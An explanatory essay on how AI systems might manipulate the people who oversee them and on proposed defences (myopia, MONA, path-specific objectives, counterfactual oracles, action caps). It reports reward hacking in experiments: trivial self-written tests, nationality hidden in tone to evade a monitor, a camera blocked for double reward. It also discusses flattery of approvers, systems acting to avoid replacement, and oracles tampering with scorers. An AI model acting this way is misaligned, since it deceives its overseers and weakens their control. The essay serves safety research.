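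Keeping the network from acting until training ends would remove much of this danger, though that is harder if the network keeps learning while in use. Krueger was quite uncertain how much the problem matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitating people may be harmless, and that designers could use only models that don't plan.

### One person copied many times

Even a perfect imitator differs from its demonstrator in one important way, which is that its owner can run thousands of copies.

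Suppose new packaging makes two strengths of a drug look alike, and Dana has a 1% chance of concluding that they are the same. If 500 hospitals each have their own manager with an independent 1% chance of making this mistake, about five will make it, and managers elsewhere may notice. If all 500 hospitals instead use copies of one imitator of Dana, the expected number is still five, but there is a 99% chance that none of them makes the mistake and a 1% chance that they all do. If they all do, no manager is left who reads the label differently, and the hospitals could use up the national supply of one strength before anyone finds out.

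This applies to errors that every copy shares, such as a false belief. Random slips matter less, because the copies would make them at different times. Speed makes shared errors worse. If a mistake goes unnoticed for a week and each hospital places 100 orders a week, Dana would place 100 orders under the false belief, while the copies would place 50,000.

Copies may also have abilities that no single person has. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says there is no reason to expect a pure imitator to become more capable than the people it imitates, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* says that imitators usually surpass people only by acting faster and more consistently. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* is less reassuring. It notes that modern systems learn from nearly everything people have written, use tools and can search through plans very quickly. Millions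 of copies could also exchange information far faster than people can talk. These views are compatible if each copy has roughly human judgment but the group can do things that no human or human organization can.

Cohen once considered using a large group of human imitations to keep anyone from building a dangerous AI. He was fairly sure that seven billion would be enough, roughly one to monitor each person, and thought that far fewer might be enough. Dai asked why this wouldn't be a potential catastrophe if the imitations' values turned out slightly inhuman. Cohen replied that the operators would control what the imitations observed and could easily reward or punish them, so the task would resemble governing a very large number of people, which he thought history had shown to be possible.

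Dai didn't think history offered a very reliable solution, and he worried that holding such power could corrupt the operators. He also asked what would happen when an imitation worked out that it was an imitation, since no demonstrator had ever been in that position. Cohen answered that one should ask what the real people would do, and that well-adjusted people wouldn't kill everyone no matter how strange things got.

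Cohen may be right about extinction, but the exchange shows that the historical record of individual people provides little evidence about what seven billion coordinated copies would do, or what their owner would ask of them.

### Safe relative to what?

"Only as safe as its human" can refer to the person's values, her beliefs, or her conduct in ordinary conditions. Each reading leads to a quite different conclusion about Dana's system.

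If the standard is her values, the claim makes the system sound safer than it is. Dana may want exactly the right things for her patients and still buy a useless drug because she believes a false report. Values are also an unreliable standard in very unfamiliar situations. One of Dai's readers asked how a person's values could be wrong there if they define right and wrong for her. Dai had no formal answer, but he thought that values people learned in familiar situations, or can justify deeply, are less arbitrary than values produced by a cosmic ray hitting the brain.

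Dana's ordinary conduct doesn't set a firm limit on how safe or how dangerous the system can be. It can be safer than she is on a normal day, because it doesn't get tired and can ask her when it is unsure. Kosoy's agent can even prevent a catastrophe that its advisor would almost certainly have failed to stop. But a system can also be more dangerous than her everyday record suggests, for instance when it runs at 500 hospitals or when she decides only the strangest 2% of orders.

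The claim is strongest when applied to the advisor's beliefs. The main theorem in *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assumes, in effect, that the advisor knows the true environment. Kosoy calls this assumption unrealistic but can't simply drop it, because an agent without such guidance can't tell a trap from an essential action in advance.

Kosoy therefore adds a corollary for an advisor who has only beliefs about the environment. It assumes that the advisor acts sensibly given those beliefs and that the agent treats them as calibrated, meaning that things the advisor considers 90% likely are true 90% of the time. As the planning horizon grows, the agent then does nearly as well as the best possible policy, judged by the advisor's beliefs. Kosoy calls this "arguably the best we can expect".

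Suppose Dana is 90% sure that a new supplier would survive a ten-year exclusive contract. The contract saves $1 million if the supplier survives and costs $4 million if it fails. An agent acting on her beliefs would value signing at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = $0.5 million, so it signs. But if the real chance of survival is 60%, signing is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4 = −$1 million. Dana herself would have signed only half the time, because big contracts make her nervous, for an average loss of $0.5 million. The agent doubles that expected loss because it acts on her mistaken belief every time.

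A second corollary covers the case in which an agent could safely learn to act well in every world the advisor considers possible. The agent then ends up doing nearly as well as possible in the real world, whatever her initial doubts. Her beliefs therefore matter most for choices that nobody can undo, or whose results arrive too late to learn from, like the ten-year contract.

An imitator depends on Dana's beliefs slightly differently, because it predicts what she would do or say. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* points out that predicting whether someone would say something is different from working out whether it is true. If Dana would call the supplier sound, an accurate imitator will too.

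The argument therefore supports a narrower claim than "only as safe as its human". A system that relies on one person to learn about irreversible dangers can't be counted on to avoid a danger she doesn't know about. It can avoid more dangers if it also has other sources, such as the supplier's accounts or a second advisor, and may avoid fewer if its advisor is corrupted. If the slanted briefings made Dana 90% sure, an agent that treats her beliefs as calibrated will sign the contract on the supplier's word.

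## Myopia as a defense

Changing an advisor usually requires a sacrifice now for a later benefit. The purchasing system's charts of wasteful spending, for example, set it back a week but could benefit it every month afterward. A system that counted only the current week would have no reason to make the charts, because it would count the lost week but none of the later gains. Myopia is attractive as a defense because designers only have to remove the later rewards that would make manipulation worthwhile, without having to recognize manipulation or even define it.

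In reinforcement learning, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. A reward k steps away counts for γ^k of its value. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35%. With γ = 0, only the present step counts. A step can be a single order or a whole episode, as in one proposal where the operator stays in a sealed room until the episode ends. For myopia to work as a defense, the step must end before the system benefits from its influence on the person. If the hospital scored its system once a quarter, a week of charts and two months of benefits would fit inside one step, and the defense would fail.

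### A short-sighted objective and a short-sighted system

A training objective is myopic if the score for each action depends only on the present step. A trained system is myopic if it gives no weight to later steps when it chooses an action. The hospital can check the objective by reading the training code, but Dana's safety depends on what the system has learned.

Training scores only behavior, and a far-sighted system can behave well at each step. Suppose one version simply places good orders, while another places them to avoid being replaced, so that it can stay in use for years. They earn the same scores and would behave differently only if the second version got a chance to sacrifice something now for a later gain. The one-step score would discourage taking such chances if they were common in training, but without them, nothing in training would separate the two versions.

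A model can also acquire foresight from its training data. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) note in *MONA* that language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. Similarly, a model may have to represent Dana's plans for the year to predict her next order well. Farquhar and colleagues add that if developers give a model a lasting "character", it may pursue long-term schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged.

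A third problem lies in the machinery around the objective, such as the way developers choose between trained models.

### How selection brought influence back

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied this problem in small simulations. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in its own inputs, as when a news recommender changes what its readers like. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and they asked what could reveal it.

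In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. Defecting always adds half a point to the present reward and takes a full point off the next one. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per round, and an agent that always cooperates earns 0. With γ = 0 the agent should defect. Defection is the safe behavior in this test because cooperating means giving up reward now to improve one's own future, much as the purchasing system does when it makes charts. The agent was about as simple as possible, with one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting.

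Under ordinary training, the agents almost always learned to defect. Further experiments added an outer loop called population-based training, which tunes learning algorithms by training many learners side by side and regularly overwriting the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. With large populations and short intervals between replacements, the agents often learned to cooperate, although each agent's objective was still completely myopic.

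This happened even when the outer loop used only one round's reward. An agent that switches to defection earns 0.5 in its first round but −0.5 in every round after that, while steady cooperators earn 0. Agents that cooperated in the past therefore tend to score higher, and the outer loop copies them.

In the other test, which involved only prediction, the learner had to guess two random numbers that both averaged zero, so the best guess for each was zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one number removed all the randomness from the other in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and reduces it by 1 in the next. Ordinary training settled on zero, but population-based training often pushed the guess above 0.5. An imitator's loss has the same form, so an outer training loop could have the same effect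 on an imitator.

Q-learning, a common algorithm, sometimes failed the prisoner's dilemma test even without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time, although only from a starting point that Krueger and colleagues had chosen to make this possible. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. It therefore credited the present action with the effects of the previous one. A purchasing system could make the same mistake. If it sends Dana charts every day, most of them arrive after earlier charts have already persuaded her, so sending a chart seems to bring a reward the same day.

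The last experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. In the simulation, showing users a topic was designed to make them more interested in it, and users who liked what they saw used the service more. Twenty recommenders learned to predict clicks. When an outer loop kept the most accurate ones, accuracy rose sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60% accurate; below that, selection slightly reduced the change. Because the influence was built into the simulation, the result doesn't show how easily real readers change, but it suggests that selecting for accuracy can increase whatever influence is available.

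Their proposed fix was context swapping, in which learners rotate through parallel copies of the environment. A learner that acts for a later benefit in one copy has moved to another before the benefit arrives, so its successor receives it. In the hospital chain, ten versions of the system would take turns with ten managers. In the two simple tests, swapping reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and selection after every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the change in users. Krueger and colleagues suspect that the copies had become so different that good behavior in one was bad behavior in another. Real purchasing managers differ from the start, so I expect swapping to work less well for them too.

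These experiments are six years old and used tiny models. Since then, Williams and colleagues have shown that language models can learn to manipulate simulated users by training directly on those users' ratings, without an outer loop. Other researchers have turned to training methods that keep the system short-sighted but still produce useful long-term behavior.

### Judging each step by its long-run merit

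A purely myopic purchasing system would never pay extra today to keep a second supplier in business for next winter. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), addresses this by having an overseer judge the future. Each action earns an immediate reward rᴵ plus an approval score rᴬ, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors actions that lead to a high total over the whole task,

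rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

while MONA favors the action with the highest rᴵ + rᴬ at the present step. The system pays the second supplier if Dana thinks it worthwhile, and training never adjusts that score according to how the winter turns out.

Farquhar and colleagues used the path test for influence incentives to prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, reward and approval, but not later ones. An ordinary agent also has an incentive to control the later ones.

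They compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program and scored points when it passed those tests. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write tests that all had the same right answer, so a trivial program could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs. This held across ten runs of each method.

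In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality, and both methods brought the average penalty below 0.002 out of 1. But the ordinary model scored higher than it could have without knowing nationality, because it had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the information, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

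The third setting was a grid in which the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and be rewarded twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's released data that the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of runs and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9%.

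The language model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a toy problem. The results are impressive within those limits, because MONA prevented schemes that the overseer couldn't detect.

### The approver becomes the target

Under MONA, Dana rather than the system judges an order's long-term value. Anything that raises her estimate of that value raises the system's score, whether or not the estimate is right. If slanted briefings have convinced her that the second supplier is about to fail, the system learns to drop that supplier.

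The natural remedy, checking Dana's approvals against results, can undo the method. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish each task and used the result as the approval score. The hidden signals came back because the frozen copy responded to the tone of the summaries. Farquhar and colleagues warn that a person could cause the same problem. If Dana completed each plan herself and approved its opening step according to how well she did, the system would gain by nudging her toward the rest of a bad plan. Using a prediction market to set the approval carries a similar risk, since traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward without explaining why.

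This is awkward for a real manager, who learns her job partly by seeing how orders turn out. Dana can use general experience to judge a new proposal, but the more closely her scores follow the system's actual results, the more MONA resembles ordinary reinforcement learning.

Approval also has to be good enough to teach the task. Heath replaced the perfect approval signal in the camera task with simple models that had learned to approve from examples. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These were mostly single runs with at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The agent may have avoided cheating only because it had learned to do very little.

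Even with good approval, MONA doesn't guarantee that a system will avoid long schemes. The first step of a scheme may happen to look good by itself, and the system can then end up by accident in a position where the remaining steps are rewarded immediately. Farquhar and colleagues consider this much less dangerous than a deliberate search for such schemes, which seems right, but they couldn't prove that myopia rules out any particular class of schemes.

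### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safe AI designs, wants to remove approval from training altogether. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (opportunities to act). Their design is meant to increase intelligence while limiting goals and affordances.

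*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal safety argument. The predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed dataset. Most text enters the dataset as a record that somebody said something. For example, "Dana wrote that the supplier is sound" is recorded as a fact about Dana, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the supplier is sound.

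This predictor can reason about the distant future, including the effects of its own answers. It is "disinterested" because training gives it no incentive to bring about one future over another. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training, which means that the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to keep must not reward or select a predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people use its answers.

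The mathematical version swaps possible futures that share the same past and are interchangeable under the prior. When these futures are swapped everywhere, training must act on the resulting predictor exactly as it acted on the original. In one example, a point moves left or right along a line, and published forecasts affect which way it goes. An invariant predictor can't draw the point toward +5 from both sides, because that would favor one future over its mirror image at −5. It could still draw the point toward zero, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on how many futures are interchangeable. "Dana trusts the system" and "Dana distrusts the system" probably aren't, since her past makes one of them more likely.

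The ban on feedback applies within a training run. Developers may later train a new predictor on a larger dataset that includes what happened after the first one's release. Nobody would have selected the first predictor for changing Dana, but she could still drift from one version of the predictor to the next.

Bengio and colleagues proved that the ideal Bayesian answer to every question is consequence-invariant. Their main theorem concerns the imperfect predictors that training actually produces. It calls a predictor dangerous if its answers would raise the odds of some specified harm beyond a set limit, even after a guardrail has withheld the answers that look harmful. The theorem says

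P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R.

Untrained, randomly initialized predictors can be sorted into bands by training loss, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. Training can multiply that share by at most C. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the risk would be at most one in a million.

Assuming C exists, the proof takes only a few lines. Bengio and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that both numbers are small. They say that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that nothing in training favors such mistakes. They give the example of a mental-health chatbot that could cause such harm only if its guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

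Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the argument is most open to doubt here. One false belief can cause thousands of mistakes in the same direction. A predictor that underestimated how much reassurance changes people could misjudge every reassuring message for the same reason. They reply that such a pattern of mistakes would still have to be rare among predictors with a similar loss, but nobody can yet calculate R or C for a real system. The argument also leaves out harm from honest mistakes and deliberate misuse, and the method for labeling the dataset exists only as a list of requirements.

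### Flattery that pays immediately

Suppose opening a proposal with "As you rightly noticed last month" raises Dana's chance of approving it from 60% to 70%. The benefit arrives in the same step, so myopic training reinforces the phrase just as much as far-sighted training would. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA can't solve sycophancy. They recommend combining it with better oversight and making each step small enough for the overseer to judge. But a flattering sentence is already about as small as a step can be. Asking the system to justify its proposals may make the problem worse by giving the system more room to persuade.

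The system's motive ends with the step, but the effects can last longer. After a thousand such openings, Dana may have become too sure of her own judgment. The system gained nothing from that change, but her overconfidence will affect every later decision she makes.

LawZero's predictor avoids the direct incentive because nobody trains it on approval. But the hospital would still need something to write the proposals. The design leaves that job to surrounding software, which may include an ordinary AI agent, and uses the predictor to block outputs that would raise the odds of harm too much. One flattering sentence would hardly change those odds. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many individually acceptable outputs could add up to a large effect, and that designers have to check the total separately.

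### Forecasts that make themselves true

Whether myopic training rewards self-fulfilling predictions depends largely on when it scores them. If a system publishes a forecast in the morning and training scores it against that evening's events, the system can raise its score within a single step by influencing those events. Training only on old records prevents this because the forecast comes too late to change the outcome. MONA also offers some protection, provided that the overseer scores the forecast without waiting to see whether it came true.

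When several forecasts would each prove accurate if published, the software around the predictor in LawZero's design chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit. It could, for example, take the forecast with the lowest predicted harm, which in the bank run example means publishing 10% rather than 90%.

That is much better than leaving the choice to chance or to a scoring rule. It helps less when the futures are equally harmless. For example, if a forecast could make either of two good catheter suppliers dominant, whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule would be choosing the winner.

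### Keeping the version people liked

Developers usually train several models, test them, and keep the one that does best. Suppose a hospital chain tests 20 myopic versions of a model for three months each, with similar groups of managers. One version happens to write long, reassuring summaries, which irritate the managers and lower approvals by 2 percentage points in the first month. By the second month the managers have stopped opening the attachments, and approvals are 5 points higher for the rest of the trial. The version's approval rate averages 2.7 points above what it would otherwise have been, so it may well be chosen. The chain would then have selected a version because it changed the managers' behavior, even though no version planned to do so.

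MONA's theorem doesn't cover how people choose between finished models, because it describes only what training rewards in each action. LawZero's rule does cover that choice, since developers may compare versions only on fixed data. For the hospital, that would mean using past cases with known answers, which the managers' moods can't affect.

Such a rule binds developers but not their customers. If five companies follow it and hospitals renew their contracts with whichever system the managers prefer, the hospitals' choices will still select for systems that managers like. This pressure is probably much weaker than in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where large populations and frequent selection made failures more common. But it never stops, and even a single release decision can matter, as when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o partly because trial users had liked it.

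### What short-sightedness costs

MONA limits a system to plans whose value its overseer can see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have rated it poorly, and a MONA system would have learned not to play it.

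The loss in performance need not be total. With a perfect overseer, MONA finds the best possible policy. If the approval scores correctly estimate how well an expert would do after each action, the system does at least as well as the expert, and it can do better by picking the best action at each step, which gives it an advantage over imitation. Still, in January 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' reward hacking. That reasoning applies to the far more capable systems built since then only if developers can still detect reward hacking in them.

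LawZero's approach also has drawbacks. Its developers can't start from an ordinary pretrained language model, can't tune the predictor on how well its answers worked for users, and must accept that it will sometimes withhold an answer. The argument that the predictor will be accurate applies in the limit of plentiful data and computing power, so its practical usefulness is unknown.

Myopia also removes the motive for good influence. A helpful colleague might spend an hour teaching Dana a better way to forecast demand so that she makes better decisions all year. A purely myopic system has no reason to do this, and a MONA system will do it only if Dana can tell beforehand that the lesson is worth her time.

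## Limits on how the AI can influence its advisor

Myopia limits how far ahead a system plans. Other proposals let the system plan ahead but limit how it can affect its advisor, Dana, by restricting its objective, its training data, its behavior or what it can tell her. Each proposal has to distinguish influence that improves Dana's judgment from influence that corrupts it.

### Scoring an action as if the advisor hadn't changed

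*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) addresses parts of the world that a system should not use as a means to an end. It calls such a part "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and deliberate action can easily harm it. A person's political beliefs might be one example. Nobody can write down which beliefs a system should encourage, so the method removes the system's incentive to change them at all.

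The designer scores an action by what it would achieve if the delicate part developed as it would have under some default action. In an influence diagram, this means ignoring every path that runs through the delicate part. In the earlier example, a neutral question to Dana was worth 7.2, and a week of charts followed by a leading question was worth 8.8. If the hospital treats her opinion as delicate, the score excludes the charts' effect on her answer. The leading question is then worth only 7.2 − 1 = 6.2, so the system asks the neutral one.

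In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects the 10. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long path, because it values the short one as if the person were still standing there. But if the person is already in the river, even because the agent accidentally pushed them, the agent takes the short path. A purchasing system could similarly exploit a change it had accidentally caused in Dana.

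Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where showing users a topic makes them more interested in it. They changed the score used to choose which recommenders survived so that it left out changes in users' interests. Interests then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. They still drifted, though, and even a recommender that chose topics at random changed its users somewhat.

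The method therefore works only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but is sturdy enough to use as a mallet. Dana's opinion of a supplier may be fairly stable, but her purchasing skills aren't, because they fade without practice.

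These path-specific effects are also difficult to calculate. Experiments alone can't reveal them over several steps, so designers need a simulator or extra assumptions. The hospital's simulator would have to predict how Dana would have answered a question nobody asked her. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. If the hospital protects Dana's opinion but not her deputy's, the system can still gain by persuading the deputy to approve orders when Dana is away.

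### Penalizing changes in what people want

A path-specific objective ignores the benefits of changing a person, but it doesn't penalize the change. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) penalize changes to users' preferences, including those that are side effects. They train a model on records of what users saw and chose, then use it to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change users' preferences.

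The penalty compares these predictions with two ways preferences could develop that the researchers consider fairly safe. Either they don't change at all, or they change as they would if the recommender picked items at random, which the researchers call "natural" change. Each item a user chooses is then scored by adding its value under the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and their natural ones. Suppose Dana now values one order at 9, but would have valued it at 2 when she started and at 3 without the system's influence. Its score is 14. An order she would value at 6 in all three cases scores 18, so the system favors it.

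In tests on simulated users, a recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but −0.08 when judged by users' initial preferences and −1.09 when judged by their natural preferences. Adding the penalty lowered engagement by about 30%, to 5.28, but raised the two preference-based safety scores to 6.21 and 4.57. A myopic recommender without the penalty scored about 2 on each safety measure, which was better than the far-sighted recommender without the penalty but worse than the one with it.

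These figures use the simulated users' true preferences, which a real company would have to estimate. When the researchers instead trained and scored recommenders with the learned model, the penalized recommender still ranked above the unpenalized one. But the model's estimates were less reliable for the unpenalized recommender, which did more harm. It estimated that recommender's total score at 7.17, when the true total was 3.36, while its estimate for the penalized one was 15.15, close to the true 15.52. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that recommenders would gain by changing users' preferences, it doesn't show how large the problem is with real users.

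### Changed compared with what?

Both methods need a baseline, a description of how the advisor would have developed if the system hadn't influenced her. If the hospital used Dana's present opinions as the baseline, the system would keep judging orders by those opinions even after she had learned about a safer drug. The hospital could instead use the opinions she would have had without the system. But if a salesman would have talked her into buying bad pumps, that baseline includes his influence, and the system gets no credit for protecting her from it.

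In a 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risks bad influence or is too cautious. Scoring a system by a person's natural preferences doesn't stop it from encouraging Derek to become an unhappy poet, since he wanted to be a poet anyway. Requiring preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system prevents this, but in most of the paper's examples it leaves doing nothing as the only acceptable policy.

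They also proposed a rule that allows helpful influence. A policy is acceptable only if every version of the person that could arise would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. Suppose the system could teach Dana a better way to forecast demand. She values the lesson at 2 today and would value it at 5 afterward. But if a supplier could flatter her into trusting her instincts completely, that version of Dana might value the lesson at −1, which is worse than doing nothing. The rule would then forbid the lesson, because one version's objection is enough, even if that version has been corrupted.

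"Doing nothing" is also hard to define once a hospital depends on the system. If the system stopped placing orders, the wards would run out of supplies, which would affect Dana. Carroll and colleagues think the basic difficulty would remain even if designers knew everyone's preferences and how they change, because someone would still have to decide which preferences count.

### Learning only from answers that nobody read

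Another approach is to train the system only on cases where it couldn't have influenced anyone. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) applies this to oracles, which are AI systems that only answer questions. People read most of a "counterfactual" oracle's answers, but it receives no reward for those. Occasionally, a randomly chosen answer is hidden from everyone, and an automatic program scores it once the outcome is known. The oracle therefore gets no reward for manipulating people, because it is rewarded only for answers that nobody read.

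Suppose the hospital asks for 10,000 forecasts a year of how many boxes of supplies a ward will use, and erases 1% of them at random. Dana reads about 9,900 and places the other 100 orders without help. The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 if the forecast o is erased and 0 otherwise, F is the number of boxes actually used, and S is a score such as minus the squared error. The system maximizes its expected reward by forecasting the average use it would expect if nobody read the forecast.

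If each unaided order costs the hospital an extra $300, the 100 erasures a year cost $30,000. At that rate, a system that needs 5,000 scored forecasts would take 50 years to collect them. Erasing 10% of forecasts would shorten this to five years, but Dana would have to place 1,000 orders a year without help. Training the system on old records first would reduce the number of scored forecasts it needs.

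The other drawback is that forecasts are less accurate when they affect events. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would otherwise earn 6 would earn 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on the erased forecasts but not on the published ones. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

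This inaccuracy can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prove false because someone acted on them. A forecast that the hospital will run out of saline is most valuable if Dana reads it and prevents the shortage.

Counterfactual oracles can answer only questions that someone can check after an erasure. To train one on whether a new supplier delivers on time, the hospital would sometimes have to buy from that supplier without seeing the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict what will happen when people read the second answer. Two hospitals in the same market could have this problem by accident. If each independently erases 1% of its forecasts, both will erase their forecasts of the same event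 only once in 10,000 cases.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the system's planning model of the world. Dana could then read every answer, but the system would need an accurate model of what happens when she reads none. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram with two copies of the world to show why the incentive disappears. The answer affects the copy where people read it, while the reward comes from the other copy.

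Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, explains the design in ordinary machine learning terms. After the system answers, a random draw decides whether the case becomes training data, so the system can't behave well only on training cases. Christiano's plan to check Arthur's work at random, without letting Hugh see what Arthur proposed, uses the same idea.

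In the comments, Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scoring program is a physical system that the oracle might tamper with. Christiano replied that ordinary training wouldn't favor tampering, so the question was what goal the trained system would have. Dai concluded that designers need a system that minimizes its error while acting as if it couldn't affect the correct answer, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

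Another problem with a human advisor is that each erasure removes the influence of only one answer. Suppose the oracle predicts which supplier Dana would choose without help. By the day of an erasure, she has already read thousands of other answers, which may have changed her habits. The training data would then include choices shaped by those answers. Choosing between versions of the oracle by their scores on erased answers could also favor versions that influence the advisor, as it can with myopic systems.

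### Staying close to the advisor's behavior

Kosoy's idea of keeping the system's policy close to the advisor's can be implemented by capping the probability of each action. If the advisor would take an action with probability p, the system may take it with probability at most kp. Suppose k is 100 and Dana would send the staff a misleading memo with a probability of one in a million at each step. The system's probability is then at most one in 10,000 per step. Over 10,000 steps, Dana has about a 1% chance of sending at least one such memo, but the system's chance could be as high as 63%.

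A cap on each step doesn't prevent a plan made of fairly ordinary steps. Suppose misleading the staff takes three steps, and Dana would take each one with a probability of 1%. She would complete the plan once in a million tries, but with k = 100, the system could take every step with certainty.

The designer could instead cap the probability of the whole sequence, which limits this plan to one in 10,000. But a cap on long sequences leaves the system little room to improve on Dana. If Dana picks the best option half the time, a system that always picks it is twice as likely as she is to pick it on each order. Over seven orders, the system is 2^7 = 128 times as likely as Dana to pick the best option every time, which exceeds the cap.

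The system also has to know p. If the hospital has 50,000 records of Dana's choices and none shows a certain action, the true probability could still be about 6 in 100,000. With k = 100, the system might then take the action up to 0.6% of the time.

Kosoy imagined a system that acts as the advisor would on her "best day". The cap makes this more likely by ruling out strange plans, good or bad, but it protects much less against ordinary manipulation. If Dana flatters a colleague in 1% of her messages, a cap of k = 100 would allow the system to do so 100 times as often, which is in every message.

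### Explaining plans in the advisor's own terms

Kosoy proposes a similar limit on communication. The system must explain its plans in a diary, using only explanations that the advisor could have written herself. This prevents it from overwhelming her with arguments that no person would think of.

Kosoy considered this insufficient, because the system could write down every argument the advisor might think of for a plan and leave out all the arguments against it. Suppose Dana could think of ten true arguments for a ten-year contract and ten against. Each argument for it doubles her odds that the contract is a good deal, and each argument against it halves them. If she starts at even odds, all 20 arguments would leave her there. The ten in favor alone would bring her to 1,024 to 1, even though every sentence in the diary is true and sounds like her.

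She hoped to strengthen the diary with an approach based on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides and a person judges. An opponent rewarded for winning would have good reason to supply the missing arguments, but it might also supply false ones that Dana can't refute. Wyeth, who would rather restrict what reaches the person, called it "an insane idea" to let a human read a debate between superintelligences.

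### Proving which advice is safe to hear

Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper also describes a simpler restriction, the "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can choose only from a list of answers that people consider safe. A purchasing system, for example, might be allowed to answer only "supplier A", "supplier B" or "wait". It couldn't flatter its human advisor or show her a misleading chart, but it could still name the wrong supplier. The list gives less protection if the system's reward depends on more than one answer, because answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination.

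Wyeth's 2025 plan is to prove mathematically which kinds of advice a person can safely hear from an AI system she doesn't trust. In the strictest version, the person asks the system to prove a mathematical statement, and a program checks the proof and tells her only whether it is valid. The system's only choice is whether to provide a valid proof, but it could still mislead her by deliberately failing to prove certain statements.

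Wyeth illustrates the problem with a gamble. A person can take $6 or play a game in which someone draws one of ten coded numbers at random. She wins $10 if the decoded number has a certain digit. She can't decode the numbers, but the AI may be able to. If it shows her that seven of them win, the game is worth at least $7, so she should play. If it shows her only five winners, it may be hiding that the other five lose, so the game may be worth only $5.

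Now suppose she knows that even the AI can't decode the other five. The AI doesn't know whether they win, so it can't have hidden them for losing, and each has an even chance of winning. The game is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = $7.50, and she should play. If she can prove that the AI can't know something, she can treat its silence about it as harmless. Wyeth's later doubts about limiting a language model's computation apply to such proofs.

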